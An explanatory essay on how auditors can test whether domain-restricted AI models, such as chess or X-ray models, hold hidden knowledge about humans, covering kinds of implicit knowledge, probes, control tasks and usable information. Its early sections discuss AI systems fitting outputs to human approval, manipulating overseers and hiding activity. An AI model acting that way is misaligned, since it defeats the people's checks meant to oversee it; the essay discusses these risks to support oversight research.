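# Implicit, unconscious, unverbalizable and inaccessible knowledge in AI audits

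## Four ways knowledge can be hidden, and why an auditor must separate them

An AI model can hold knowledge that its ordinary output never shows. An audit is an organised attempt to find out whether a model holds some specified knowledge, and most of the vocabulary for auditing comes from the study of people. Psychologists and philosophers have long described knowledge that people use without noticing, cannot put into words, or cannot recall when asked. Writers often call all of these "implicit" or "tacit", which is a problem for auditors because a test that would expose one kind of hidden knowledge can miss another.

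The problem is most severe with domain-restricted models, which developers train on one subject area with the intention that they lack knowledge of humans and of themselves. One such model might be trained only on records of chess games and return a move for each board position. Another might return a diagnosis for each chest X-ray. Neither can produce a sentence, so an auditor can't ask it about people. Yet people played many of those games, and the X-rays show people's bodies, so the auditor has to judge whether the model learned anything about people from them. The absence of any statement about people in its output is weak evidence that it learned nothing, because it couldn't make such a statement even if it had.

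### Why anyone would want a model that knows nothing about people

Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, make the case for AI systems without human models in their essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" broadly, for anything a system has learned about what people want, approve of or do. Their main argument concerns independent checks. Suppose engineers ask a powerful AI system to design a city's transit network, try it on invented city data, and like the designs it produces. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it does have one, it may have fitted the design to human approval, which the engineers are using as their check. The system's outputs and the auditors' judgement then share more mutual information, meaning that knowing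 one removes more of the uncertainty about the other. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay in the Alignment Newsletter, compared human approval to a test set, the data that developers hold back from training to get an unbiased score.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models does not completely remove the problem. Engineers who reject a flawed design debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they fail to spot. But this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not within the system's own search for a good answer.

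Their next argument is that a bug could leave a system pursuing the wrong objective, and the worst outcomes seem to require information about people. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes a system do the opposite of what was intended, which is much less frightening if the intended goal was solving puzzles than if it was satisfying human preferences. A good psychological model of humans would also greatly help a system hide its activity or manipulate an overseer. They add, more tentatively, that a detailed model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration.

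The most important difficulty for an audit is that even tasks that look independent of people leak some information about the people who set them. A transit network serves human passengers, so its specification almost inevitably reflects them, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer. A model can therefore learn something about humans even when its developer has carefully chosen a narrow subject.

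Shah accepted the reasoning but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued in the Alignment Newsletter that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so a useful system has to absorb a lot of information about what they want. A system that understands all of that information has a human model, "maybe implicit". Without one, he argued, the system would not be very useful, and developers would use something else. He also thought the research helps only if developers hold off on building the most useful systems until they have solved the problems with human models. That would take either very strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of everyone else, and he thought the second was particularly unlikely.

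The two sides came closer two years later, in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) edited as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant had refined his worry into one about inspection. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell a model that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about humans, but he saw no hope of telling a model that manipulates its overseers from one that models them for legitimate reasons. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder as the task gets closer to manipulation. He wanted to treat human modelling as a matter of degree, say from 0 to 10, that depends mainly on the task. He also favoured steering AI towards subjects such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

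Shah's objection about usefulness seems strong against a general assistant but much weaker against a chess engine, whose task can be specified exactly without reference to people. A model that reads X-rays falls somewhere in between, because its labels usually come from radiologists and reflect their habits. The objection doesn't settle whether the finished chess or X-ray model is free of human knowledge. Garrabrant's hope depends on someone being able to check this, and Shah's phrase "maybe implicit" is a warning about how the check could fail.

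Developers of language models already attempt something weaker, removing one topic from the training data and keeping the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model durably lacks a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge if its developers delete the relevant documents before training, using a list of prohibited terms and then machine-learning classifiers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly filtered out text about AI, a step towards a model with little information about systems like itself. Its blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but "minimal" AI-related content remained in the filtered corpus. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes the general point that it is hard to be sure a filter has caught everything in such large datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better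 on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Knowledge about human beings is a very broad domain, but a blocklist works on words, so it would miss whatever the moves in a chess record reveal about the players.

### The four notions, and cases that pull them apart

*Implicit knowledge* is information that shapes a system's processing although the system does not store it as a separate item. *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, Drayson's survey for a philosophy handbook, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "knows" to get its queen out early. The program contains no such rule. The tendency comes from how it handles everything else, but an observer who watched enough games could write the rule down in a sentence. Many writers, including Drayson, use "implicit" for any knowledge that its holder cannot articulate. The narrower sense is more useful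 to an auditor because calling knowledge implicit is then a claim about storage, which someone could check.

*Unconscious knowledge* is knowledge that a subject uses without being aware of having it. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives a mild case, the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters MT. Most people have to think before they find "dreamt", though they have spelled it correctly for years, using knowledge they would not have listed among the things they know. Once they are given the word, they can easily say that it ends in MT, so a fact can be absent from someone's mind and still be easy to put into words. Psychologists have looked for stronger cases, in which people act on information and sincerely deny having it.

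*Unverbalizable knowledge* is knowledge that its holder cannot express in words, whether or not the holder is aware of it. For example, people who can tie a shoelace know that they can, but if they tried to explain how over the telephone to someone who had never seen a bow, they would fail to convey most of what they know.

*Inaccessible knowledge* is knowledge that a named process cannot recover with a stated amount of data and computation. For example, a spreadsheet opened in a plain text editor appears as meaningless characters, even though every figure is still in the file and the right program can display them. The figures are inaccessible through the text editor for reasons that have nothing to do with awareness or language.

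These cases also show that knowledge hidden in one way may not be hidden in another. The chess program's rule is implicit, but a spectator can easily recover it. Knowledge of how to tie a shoelace can't be put into words, but a video of the fingers would capture a good part of it.

### What Dummett and Polanyi ran together

The standard definition of explicit knowledge, for which Drayson cites the philosopher Michael Dummett's *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), requires that the knower can introspect what they know and articulate it as a statement. Other versions allow some help from suitable questions or prompts. Any knowledge that doesn't meet the definition is implicit. This works fairly well for adults who can talk, because in them awareness, speech and recall mostly go together. But the definition combines awareness and articulation in one test, so a person who is aware of how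 they tie their shoelaces but can't put it into words is classed with a person who acts on something they have no idea they know.

Under Dummett's definition, all of a domain-restricted model's knowledge counts as implicit. A chess model cannot state how a bishop moves, though nearly every move it makes depends on that. Its knowledge of bishops is therefore implicit, and so would be any knowledge it had of the people who played the games. An auditor's finding that the model had "no explicit knowledge of humans" would be true of any chess model, whether or not it had learned something about people.

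People may also be unable to state what they know for different reasons. Drayson describes several that cognitive psychologists have proposed. The brain may store the information in a subsystem that shares no information with those that produce speech, which is one account of why speakers cannot recite the grammar of their own language. The information may be in the wrong format, more like a map than a sentence. Or the brain may not represent it at all, as with the chess program and its queen. In each case, an outside observer sees only that the person cannot say what they know. Someone able to look inside would have to search in quite different ways, because an isolated record can be found, but a tendency spread over the whole system is not stored as a record.

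Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) opens with the examples of cycling and swimming. A cyclist can keep their balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they do it. In Polanyi's account, we know some things by attending to them (focal knowing) and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else (subsidiary knowing). The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments, and turning full attention to those adjustments would disrupt the ride. A doctor who recognises a disease by its look, or anyone who recognises a face, likewise relies on details they cannot list.

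Polanyi argues that people can teach knowledge they cannot fully put into words. When someone learns from another person to cycle or to diagnose, the pupil must make an intelligent effort to work out what the teacher means. To that extent, the pupil discovers something the teacher did not manage to say.

Tacit knowing may or may not be unconscious. A skier going downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not name the principles that keep him upright. In an experiment Polanyi cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Both are tacit, but only the twitch is unconscious. Polanyi warned that subsidiary and unconscious knowledge "must not be identified" with each other, but his term "tacit" covers both, so an auditor who uses it has to specify which kind is meant.

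### Three facts about a knower and one about a search

Implicit, unconscious and unverbalizable describe how the holder of the knowledge stores it, whether the holder is aware of it, and whether the holder can express it. Inaccessibility also depends on who or what is trying to recover the knowledge. A complete claim of inaccessibility has the form "process *p* cannot recover content *c* within budget *b*", where the budget covers data and computation. If any of the three is missing, the claim has no definite meaning. For example, calling the spreadsheet inaccessible makes sense only if we name a process, such as the text editor, that cannot recover its contents.

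Elga and Rayo argue that people's access to information similarly depends on the prompt. In their example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. He can immediately give her apartment number when told her name, but he can't recall her name when given the apartment number. Saying simply that he believes Ogden lives in 23-H would imply that he can answer both questions, and saying that he doesn't would imply that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an access table, which lists the information he can use in response to each kind of prompt. They leave open what mechanism lies behind the entries, so the same sort of table could describe creatures built in completely different ways. This makes it convenient for comparing a person with a chess model.

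Their other example shows how what can be found depends on the search budget. In the days of printed directories, computer hackers prized the reverse phone book, which listed subscribers by number instead of by name. It contained the same entries as the ordinary book, but finding who had a given number in the ordinary book would have meant reading through hundreds of pages. A hacker could have done that in a few days, but not in a minute. A failed search therefore supports only a limited conclusion, because a larger budget would recover at least as much and might recover more. An auditor who stopped at a budget of *b* has no direct evidence of what 10*b* would recover.

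Changing the process can matter as much as using more resources. Polanyi recalls that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi also grants that motion studies, which analyse a performer's movements in detail, can identify some muscular acts that a cyclist could never describe, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete.

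For an auditor, unverbalizable and inaccessible knowledge differ in who is trying to express or extract it. Knowledge is unverbalizable when its holder can't put it into words, which remains true of a cyclist even after a physicist has written down how bicycles balance. Knowledge is inaccessible when a specified procedure, very often the auditor's, can't extract it. The border is not perfectly sharp, since speech is also a process, and unverbalizable knowledge could also be described as inaccessible to it.

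| Notion | Question for the auditor | What it describes | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Does the system store this as a separate item, or does it only show in how the system works? | The knower's storage | A chess program brings its queen out early with no rule to that effect |
| Unconscious | Does the subject use this without being aware of having it? | The knower's awareness | A good speller cannot think of a word ending in MT |
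| Unverbalizable | Can the holder put this into words? | The knower's powers of expression | A person can tie a shoelace and cannot explain how |
| Inaccessible | Can this process recover the content with this much data and computation? | A relation between content, process and budget | A text editor cannot display a spreadsheet |

Auditors can easily mix up the rows and draw the wrong conclusion. One might search a chess model for a stored description of human players, find none, and clear the model, even though its knowledge of them is implicit in how it picks moves. Another might treat the model's inability to talk about people as a finding about what it contains. A third might report that the knowledge is absent after one method fails, even though the auditor has shown only that this method did not reach it at this budget. The unconscious row also presupposes a subject who could have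 been aware of the knowledge, and it is far from obvious that a chess model is one.

### The basic tools of an audit

A *reporting process* is any way a model's knowledge can come out, such as an answer, a confidence rating, a move in a board game, or a reading of the model's internal states. If the model cannot speak, the auditor has to use processes that don't depend on language. Moves are the easiest to collect. The other tools examine the model's internals or change the model.

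*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A chess network turns a board position into a long list of numbers, turns that list into another, and repeats this through many layers until it outputs a move. An auditor with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled, so the auditor can answer very few questions from the recording alone.

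A *probe* is a small model that the auditor trains to predict some fact from another model's activations. For example, to test whether a chess model registers how strong the players are, she can run it on thousands of games, record the activations, and train a probe to predict the players' ratings from them. If the probe does well on games it has not seen, the activations contain information about playing strength in a form that this probe can read. This result does not show whether the chess model uses that information.

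*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller, more specific dataset, to adapt it to a task. An auditor can use it to measure how much extra training a model needs before some knowledge shows up in its behaviour, because knowledge already present should surface quickly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered biothreat material out of the training data. The models remained resistant to malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 optimisation steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related data. This is a well-formed inaccessibility result because it specifies the content (biothreat knowledge), the process (fine-tuning) and the budget (the number of steps and tokens). It applies only to the model by itself, which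 may still acquire the knowledge through an external tool such as online search.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to test whether its behaviour changes too. The auditor could alter the activations from which her probe reads playing strength, so that a game between masters registers as one between beginners, while leaving the board unchanged. If the chess model now predicts beginners' moves, it was probably using the information. If its predictions stay the same, it may have contained the information without using it, or the auditor may have altered only one of several copies.

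## Deciding what counts as the model holding the knowledge

Suppose an auditor gives a chess model a game between two beginners, and the model correctly predicts that one of them will overlook an attack by a distant bishop. Over many games, its predictions fit the rule "beginners overlook distant bishops", so it may know something about beginners. But the same predictions could also fit a rule that isn't about people, such as "a game that already contains several blunders will soon contain another". Before she tests anything, the auditor has to decide what would count as the model knowing one of these rules and not the other.

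### When behaviour fits more than one rule

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised this problem about grammar. He imagined two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from the old system and boys at another from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit, or correctly describe, the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it.

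The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed that native speakers follow a grammar without being able to state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that speakers follow one grammar and not another that yields the same sentences. One grammar might divide a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. He argued that asking the speakers which division is right would not help, because the linguists themselves do not yet know what the question means. The evidence would have to come from something speakers are disposed to do besides accepting the same sentences, such as making certain inferences and not others.

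A domain-restricted model cannot state any rule, so in Quine's strict sense no rule guides it. An auditor who says such a model knows anything has to use the in-between notion and supply the evidence Quine asked for.

New inputs can sometimes distinguish between rules that fit a model's existing answers equally well. The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier whose answers fit two such rules. One uses ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and the other uses pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate them, but it is hard to know which pictures to try. Budding also cites a 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues that a successful classifier recognised some horses by a watermark. All the horse pictures in the training data had the mark, and nobody had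 noticed because the test pictures came from the same collection. Even a well-chosen picture eliminates only some of the candidate rules, and it doesn't show what inside the classifier produces the answers.

### Fifteen rules or 125 memorised strings

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed settling such cases by looking at causes inside the system. His example is a system that reads three-letter strings aloud. Each position has five possible letters, so there are 125 strings. One design contains 15 rules, each of which gives the sound of one letter in one position. Another has no such rules and stores all 125 strings with their pronunciations. Both designs produce the same output for every string, so no test that uses only these strings can tell them apart.

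Damage can reveal the difference between the two designs. If the 15-rule design loses its rule for an initial *b*, all 5 × 5 = 25 strings that begin with *b* go wrong and the other 100 are unaffected. If the memorising design loses one stored item, only one string goes wrong. Davies holds that a system knows a rule if it contains a "causal common factor", a single mechanism that helps to produce every output the rule covers. He called this tacit knowledge, using "tacit" more narrowly than Polanyi did. The 15-rule design has tacit knowledge of its rules, while the memorising design only behaves as if it did.

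A system could also mix the two designs by memorising the 25 possible pairs of opening letters and using rules for the five final letters, for 30 parts in all. Losing one pair would disturb five strings, and losing one final-letter rule would disturb 25. This system knows the rules for final letters but not those for opening letters. The question of whether a system knows the rules may have no single answer, so an auditor has to ask about one rule at a time.

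The designs also differ in how many examples they need. Five well-chosen strings contain all fifteen letters, so a system that learned each letter's sound separately could in principle pronounce the other 120 strings after training on only those five. The memorising design would need training on all 125. An auditor who can train a copy of a model could withhold some cases from training and test whether the copy handles them anyway.

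Davies's test largely meets Quine's demand, because it links the claim about rules to a difference that someone could observe. Observing it requires access to the inside of the system. In people, such damage comes from injury or illness and rarely removes just one rule, but an auditor can damage a copy of a chess model as often as she likes. If the model has a common factor for beginners, disabling it should change the predictions for beginners' games across many openings and leave those for masters' games alone. If the predictions change for scattered individual games instead, the model has probably memorised those games.

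### Whether neural networks pass the test

The letter-reading system has clearly separated parts, unlike a neural network, and Davies doubted that networks could have tacit knowledge. He set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something (semantic description). A common factor must produce the outputs that belong together (causal systematicity). The inputs that belong together must share a property that sends them all to that common factor (syntactic structure). In the 15-rule design, the shared property is the letter *b*.

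Davies thought that networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent an input as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two inputs have no identical part, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will process both.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical part, as long as the network places them close together. A language model's embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this closeness lets the network recognise related inputs and process them the same way.

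Closeness alone seems too weak to do this. The lists for "Paris" and "Berlin" are also similar, since both are European capitals, yet a model has to keep facts about the two cities separate. The coffee example may have a simpler answer. In many current language models, the first layer gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, and later layers adjust the list to the context. Two inputs therefore share an identical part when a word recurs, but not when a paraphrase avoids the word. In either case, the argument depends on evidence that related inputs go through a common mechanism.

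For this, Budding uses experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on how an early language model stores facts. They first corrupted the model's activations until it could no longer correctly complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most. They then rewrote the weights of one such module to make the model place the tower in Rome. This edit resembles Davies's damage test. If the module is a common factor, the edit should also change the model's answers to paraphrases (like the 25 strings that go wrong together) and leave unrelated facts unchanged (like the other 100). The edits mostly did both, though neither score was perfect.

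Hase and colleagues (2023) then found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the first step had located the fact. This weakens the argument more than it may seem to, because a successful edit shows only that the model will use a fact placed in that module. The original fact might still be somewhere else, overridden by the new one. Budding accepts that the method may not reliably find the common factors. She adds that networks often repeat the same work in several layers and use the same units for several purposes, and she calls the evidence preliminary.

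Her argument makes it hard to claim that networks could never have tacit knowledge, but it gives no reason to assume that a given chess or X-ray model has any particular piece of it.

### Three things that writers call implicit

Davies's rules are built into the way a system processes its inputs, which is close to the sense of "implicit" that suits an auditor best, but his standard is stricter. If no single mechanism produces all the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program, the program fails Davies's test, and he would say it only behaves as if it knew the rule. An auditor who still wants to count the queen rule as knowledge has to accept that knowledge can be spread over a whole system, with no single part she could disable to confirm it.

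Dennett also discussed a different kind of implicit information, which is whatever follows logically from what a system has explicitly stored. A database with the entries "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Carl" implicitly contains the information that Ann is taller than Carl, even if no program has ever worked this out. Counting all such information as knowledge would credit a system with knowing far too much. The psychologists Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, point out that a mathematician who knows Peano's axioms, a short list of assumptions about the whole numbers, does not know all the mathematics that follows from them. For an audit, implied information matters if the model can derive it with a realistic amount of computation. An X-ray model that registers bone density and the state of the joints has information it could use to estimate a patient's age,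 but it may never combine that information.

The remaining use of "implicit" comes from the same two psychologists, Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*. Someone who calls a man a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried without saying so. In the same way, they argue, a mental representation can make one part of a fact explicit and leave the rest implicit. They illustrate this with a game described by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which a player sees an animal and calls out "cat" or "dog". Calling out "cat" conveys that this particular animal is a cat, but the player's vocabulary distinguishes only kinds of animal, so the property of being a cat is explicit and the individual that has it is implicit.

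Dienes and Perner order what a system can make explicit when it knows a fact, and argue that it can make a later item explicit only if it has made the earlier ones explicit too. The order starts with the property, followed by the individual and the attribution of the property to it. The next item is whether the whole is a present fact. A child who knows she is pretending that a banana is a telephone must be able to mark "this is a telephone" as not a fact. The last items are the knower's attitude and the knower. Making the attitude explicit involves representing where a belief came from and whether it is accurate, which lets someone tell seeing from guessing. The table applies this order to a chess model.

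| What becomes explicit | Someone looking at a cat | What a chess model would register |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Cat" | Beginner's play, with no player attached |
| Individual and attribution | "This is a cat" | White is a beginner |
| Fact and time | "It is a fact that this is now a cat" | White really is a beginner in this game, and not just in some imagined one |
| Attitude and self | "I know that this is a cat" | It has identified White's level and is not guessing |

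The lowest step is enough to affect behaviour. Dienes and Perner suggest that when an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice, their minds register the property without attaching it to any event. They then say "butter" more often than they otherwise would when asked to name milk products, but they can't report which word they just saw because they have no representation of having seen one.

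Much the same could be true of a chess model. It might respond to beginner's play without representing that there is a player who is a beginner. Games between unequal opponents could test this. If a beginner plays White against a master, a model that registers only beginner's play should predict weaker moves from both sides, while a model that attributes it to White should predict them only from White.

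Two other psychologists, Luis Jiménez and Axel Cleeremans, objected that under this theory the implicit part of knowledge never causes anything, because the explicit part explains every effect that knowledge has on behaviour. They believed that knowledge could be entirely implicit and still affect behaviour.

Perner and Dienes replied that the implicit part plays a causal role, but outside the head. For example, a mind might only be able to switch between a "cat" state and a "lion" state. A particular cat has to be there to switch it to "cat", and smiling instead of running away is the right response only because that cat is real. They concluded that implicit knowledge does have effects, though fewer than explicit knowledge, which allows more internal distinctions.

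This answers the charge, but it means an auditor can test only the explicit part, such as the state that responds to beginner's play. If the implicit part makes no difference inside the system, she can't detect it in the activations or change it by an intervention. The two sides may also have been discussing different kinds of knowledge. Knowledge that is entirely implicit and still affects behaviour sounds more like one of Davies's wired-in rules, which do make a difference inside the system.

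### Present, decodable and used

These debates suggest a simpler working distinction for facts that vary from input to input, such as a player's strength or a patient's age. Information about such a fact can be present in the inputs, decodable from the activations, or used by the model.

It is *present in the inputs* if some method, however powerful, could predict the fact better with the inputs than without them. An X-ray of a hip contains information about the patient's age in this sense, whatever model processes it. If X is the fact, S the input and A the activations that a fixed model computes from S alone, then their mutual information obeys

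I(X; A) ≤ I(X; S).

The model can lose information about the patient's age as it processes the image, but it can't add any. If the inputs contain none, the auditor doesn't need to look for it in the model.

A fact is *decodable* if a named probe, trained on a stated amount of data, can predict it from the activations on new inputs better than a suitable baseline. The result depends on both the activations and the probe, and how informative it is depends heavily on how the auditor trains and controls the probe.

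A model *uses* information about a fact if changing only the part of the activations that carries the information changes the output in the way we would expect if the fact were different. For example, if an X-ray model uses age to diagnose arthritis, editing its activations to represent a patient as older should make it more likely to diagnose arthritis.

A model could use information that a simple probe fails to find, and a probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. Many researchers assume that networks represent each feature of an input as a direction in the space of activations. The simplest probes look for such directions, so they could miss information represented in another way. The Alignment Forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a weak form of this assumption, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form that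 covers essentially all features. According to the post, the weak form is well supported but the strong form is much more speculative, since finding many such directions is not necessarily strong evidence that everything in the network works this way.

General rules need a different test, because a probe learns by comparing inputs for which a fact holds with inputs for which it doesn't. "White is a beginner" is true of some games and false of others, so a probe can learn to predict it. "Beginners overlook distant bishops" is not a fact about any one game. If the model has learned this rule, the rule is built into its weights and applies to every game it processes, so the probe has no contrasting inputs to learn from. The auditor needs Davies's kind of test, which involves disabling a candidate mechanism or checking the model on cases that weren't in its training data.

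An audit for hidden knowledge should test what information the model uses. Presence in the inputs is not enough, because then every model that reads X-rays would know its patients' ages, even one with random weights. Decodability is a better guide, but a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the age itself from activations that still contain most of the image. Only use connects the information to what the model does, and what the model does was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. Perner and Dienes define a representation as a state that reflects distinctions in the environment and governs behaviour accordingly, so their definition also requires use.

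The auditor should still report decodable information, under its own heading. Further training might teach the model to use information it had previously only encoded, and knowing where information can be decoded helps the auditor choose where to try an intervention. When she reports whether the model uses the information, she also has to state which outputs and inputs she tested. An X-ray model that doesn't use age when detecting fractures may use it when detecting arthritis.

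## Searching with probes and questions, and saying what each can reach

Whether a fact can be decoded depends on the probe, but the inequality I(X; A) ≤ I(X; S) limits only what a reader with unlimited time could learn. An auditor has a few kinds of probe, some thousands of labelled games and perhaps a week, so she needs a measure of how much her probes can extract within those limits.

### Information that a given reader can use

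*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone without the key learns almost nothing from them.

Their remedy is to define information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule f takes the evidence x and returns probabilities for the fact y. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise, in bits, under the best rule in the family:

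H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader gets no evidence. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing by the standard measure, but it turns a text that the reader can't use into one that she can.

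A neural network does something similar from layer to layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gives the example of a network that detects lions in photographs. Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it, but later layers can put it into a form that a very simple probe can read.

An example shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose half of all chess players are beginners and opponents meet at random. Let a = 1 if White is a beginner, b = 1 if Black is a beginner, and y = 1 if exactly one of them is, which makes the game a mismatch. Then y = a XOR b. With no evidence, the reader has one bit of uncertainty about y. Knowing a and b together removes all of it, but knowing either one alone removes none, as *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) sets out for this standard case.

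If the reader is a logistic regression, the usual linear probe, it computes a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts the score into a probability that y = 1. To classify every game correctly, it would need positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The probe could get three of the four cases right, but it would lose more bits on the fourth than it gained on the others. The best logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every game a probability of one half. The uncertainty about y stays at one bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

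A two-layer network can first compute h = max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 only if both players are beginners. Then a + b − 2h equals y in all four cases. By scaling up its output, the network can bring its probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as we like, so it extracts 1 − 0 = 1 bit from the same a and b that the other reader received.

An auditor who ran only the logistic regression would report that the model has no information about mismatches, even though it has all of it. Linear probes may do better on real networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports an observation by Marks that models commonly contain directions from which a linear probe can read the XOR of two features. But these directions can also mislead an auditor. A probe for "White is a beginner" trained only on games in which Black is a master may instead learn "the game is a mismatch", because the two labels agree on every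 training game and differ only when Black is a beginner.

### Choosing the reader

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a model holds the information. A linear probe tests only for directions, while a more flexible probe can detect more forms but may compute the answer itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a *control task* to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They first trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and retrained the probes. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They call the gap between the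 real and control scores *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

The control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. In chess, a probe could memorise which openings masters prefer, so the auditor might give each opening a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will let the model recover when they are copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning lead to recovery more often, so a probe could rely on position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers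 in the main text beat the shuffled control.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If the probe needed no help from the activations, it should do equally well on any activations. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection seems partly right to me, but only if the control score is treated as conclusive. The score is still useful as a warning that a shortcut is available.

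Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing between weak and strong probes by measuring a probe's effort as well as its accuracy. They imagine Alice sending labels to Bob, who already has the activations. If a simple rule links the activations to the labels, Alice can send the rule and a few corrections. Otherwise, she has to send something closer to the full list of labels. On one ELMo layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470. On the lowest layer, the probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real labels still took fewer kilobits to send.

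The auditor can also run probes of different strengths. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, widens the probe step by step and compares its scores on true and shuffled labels. If extra width raises the score much more on true labels than on shuffled ones, the activations probably contain information that the narrower probes missed.

### How much labelled data

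More labelled data helps a probe find information, but it also helps the probe memorise. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained language networks with an untrained one that had random weights. Probes trained on all the labelled data scored almost as well on the untrained network as on the best trained network, within 3 percentage points on parts of speech and within 8 on a harder grammatical task. With 1% of the data, probes on the untrained network did worse than those on every trained network, and worse than giving each word its most common label.

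Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recognising neighbouring words and memorising which labels went with them. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. An auditor who used only the full dataset could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the untrained network encoded a good deal of grammar.

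Too little data causes the opposite error. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate of usable information can be from the truth. For typical families of probes, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many games. More flexible families need more games to begin with, so a two-layer probe that fails on 200 games may have had too few. The auditor should plot the probe's score against the amount of data and report the whole curve. If the score is still rising at the last point, she needs more data to finish the search.

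### Which layers, and compared with what

Information can be easy to read in one layer and hard to read in the next, so an auditor who searches only the last layer can miss it. But if the auditor tries thirty layers and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of electrical brain recordings, addresses this by picking the layer on one set of recordings and scoring it once on another. For comparison, it also runs the same probe on a copy of each model with random weights, and on a simple summary of the signal's strength in five frequency bands. These models are domain-restricted, and an auditor of a chess model could use almost the same design, replacing the frequency bands with piece counts and the number of blunders.

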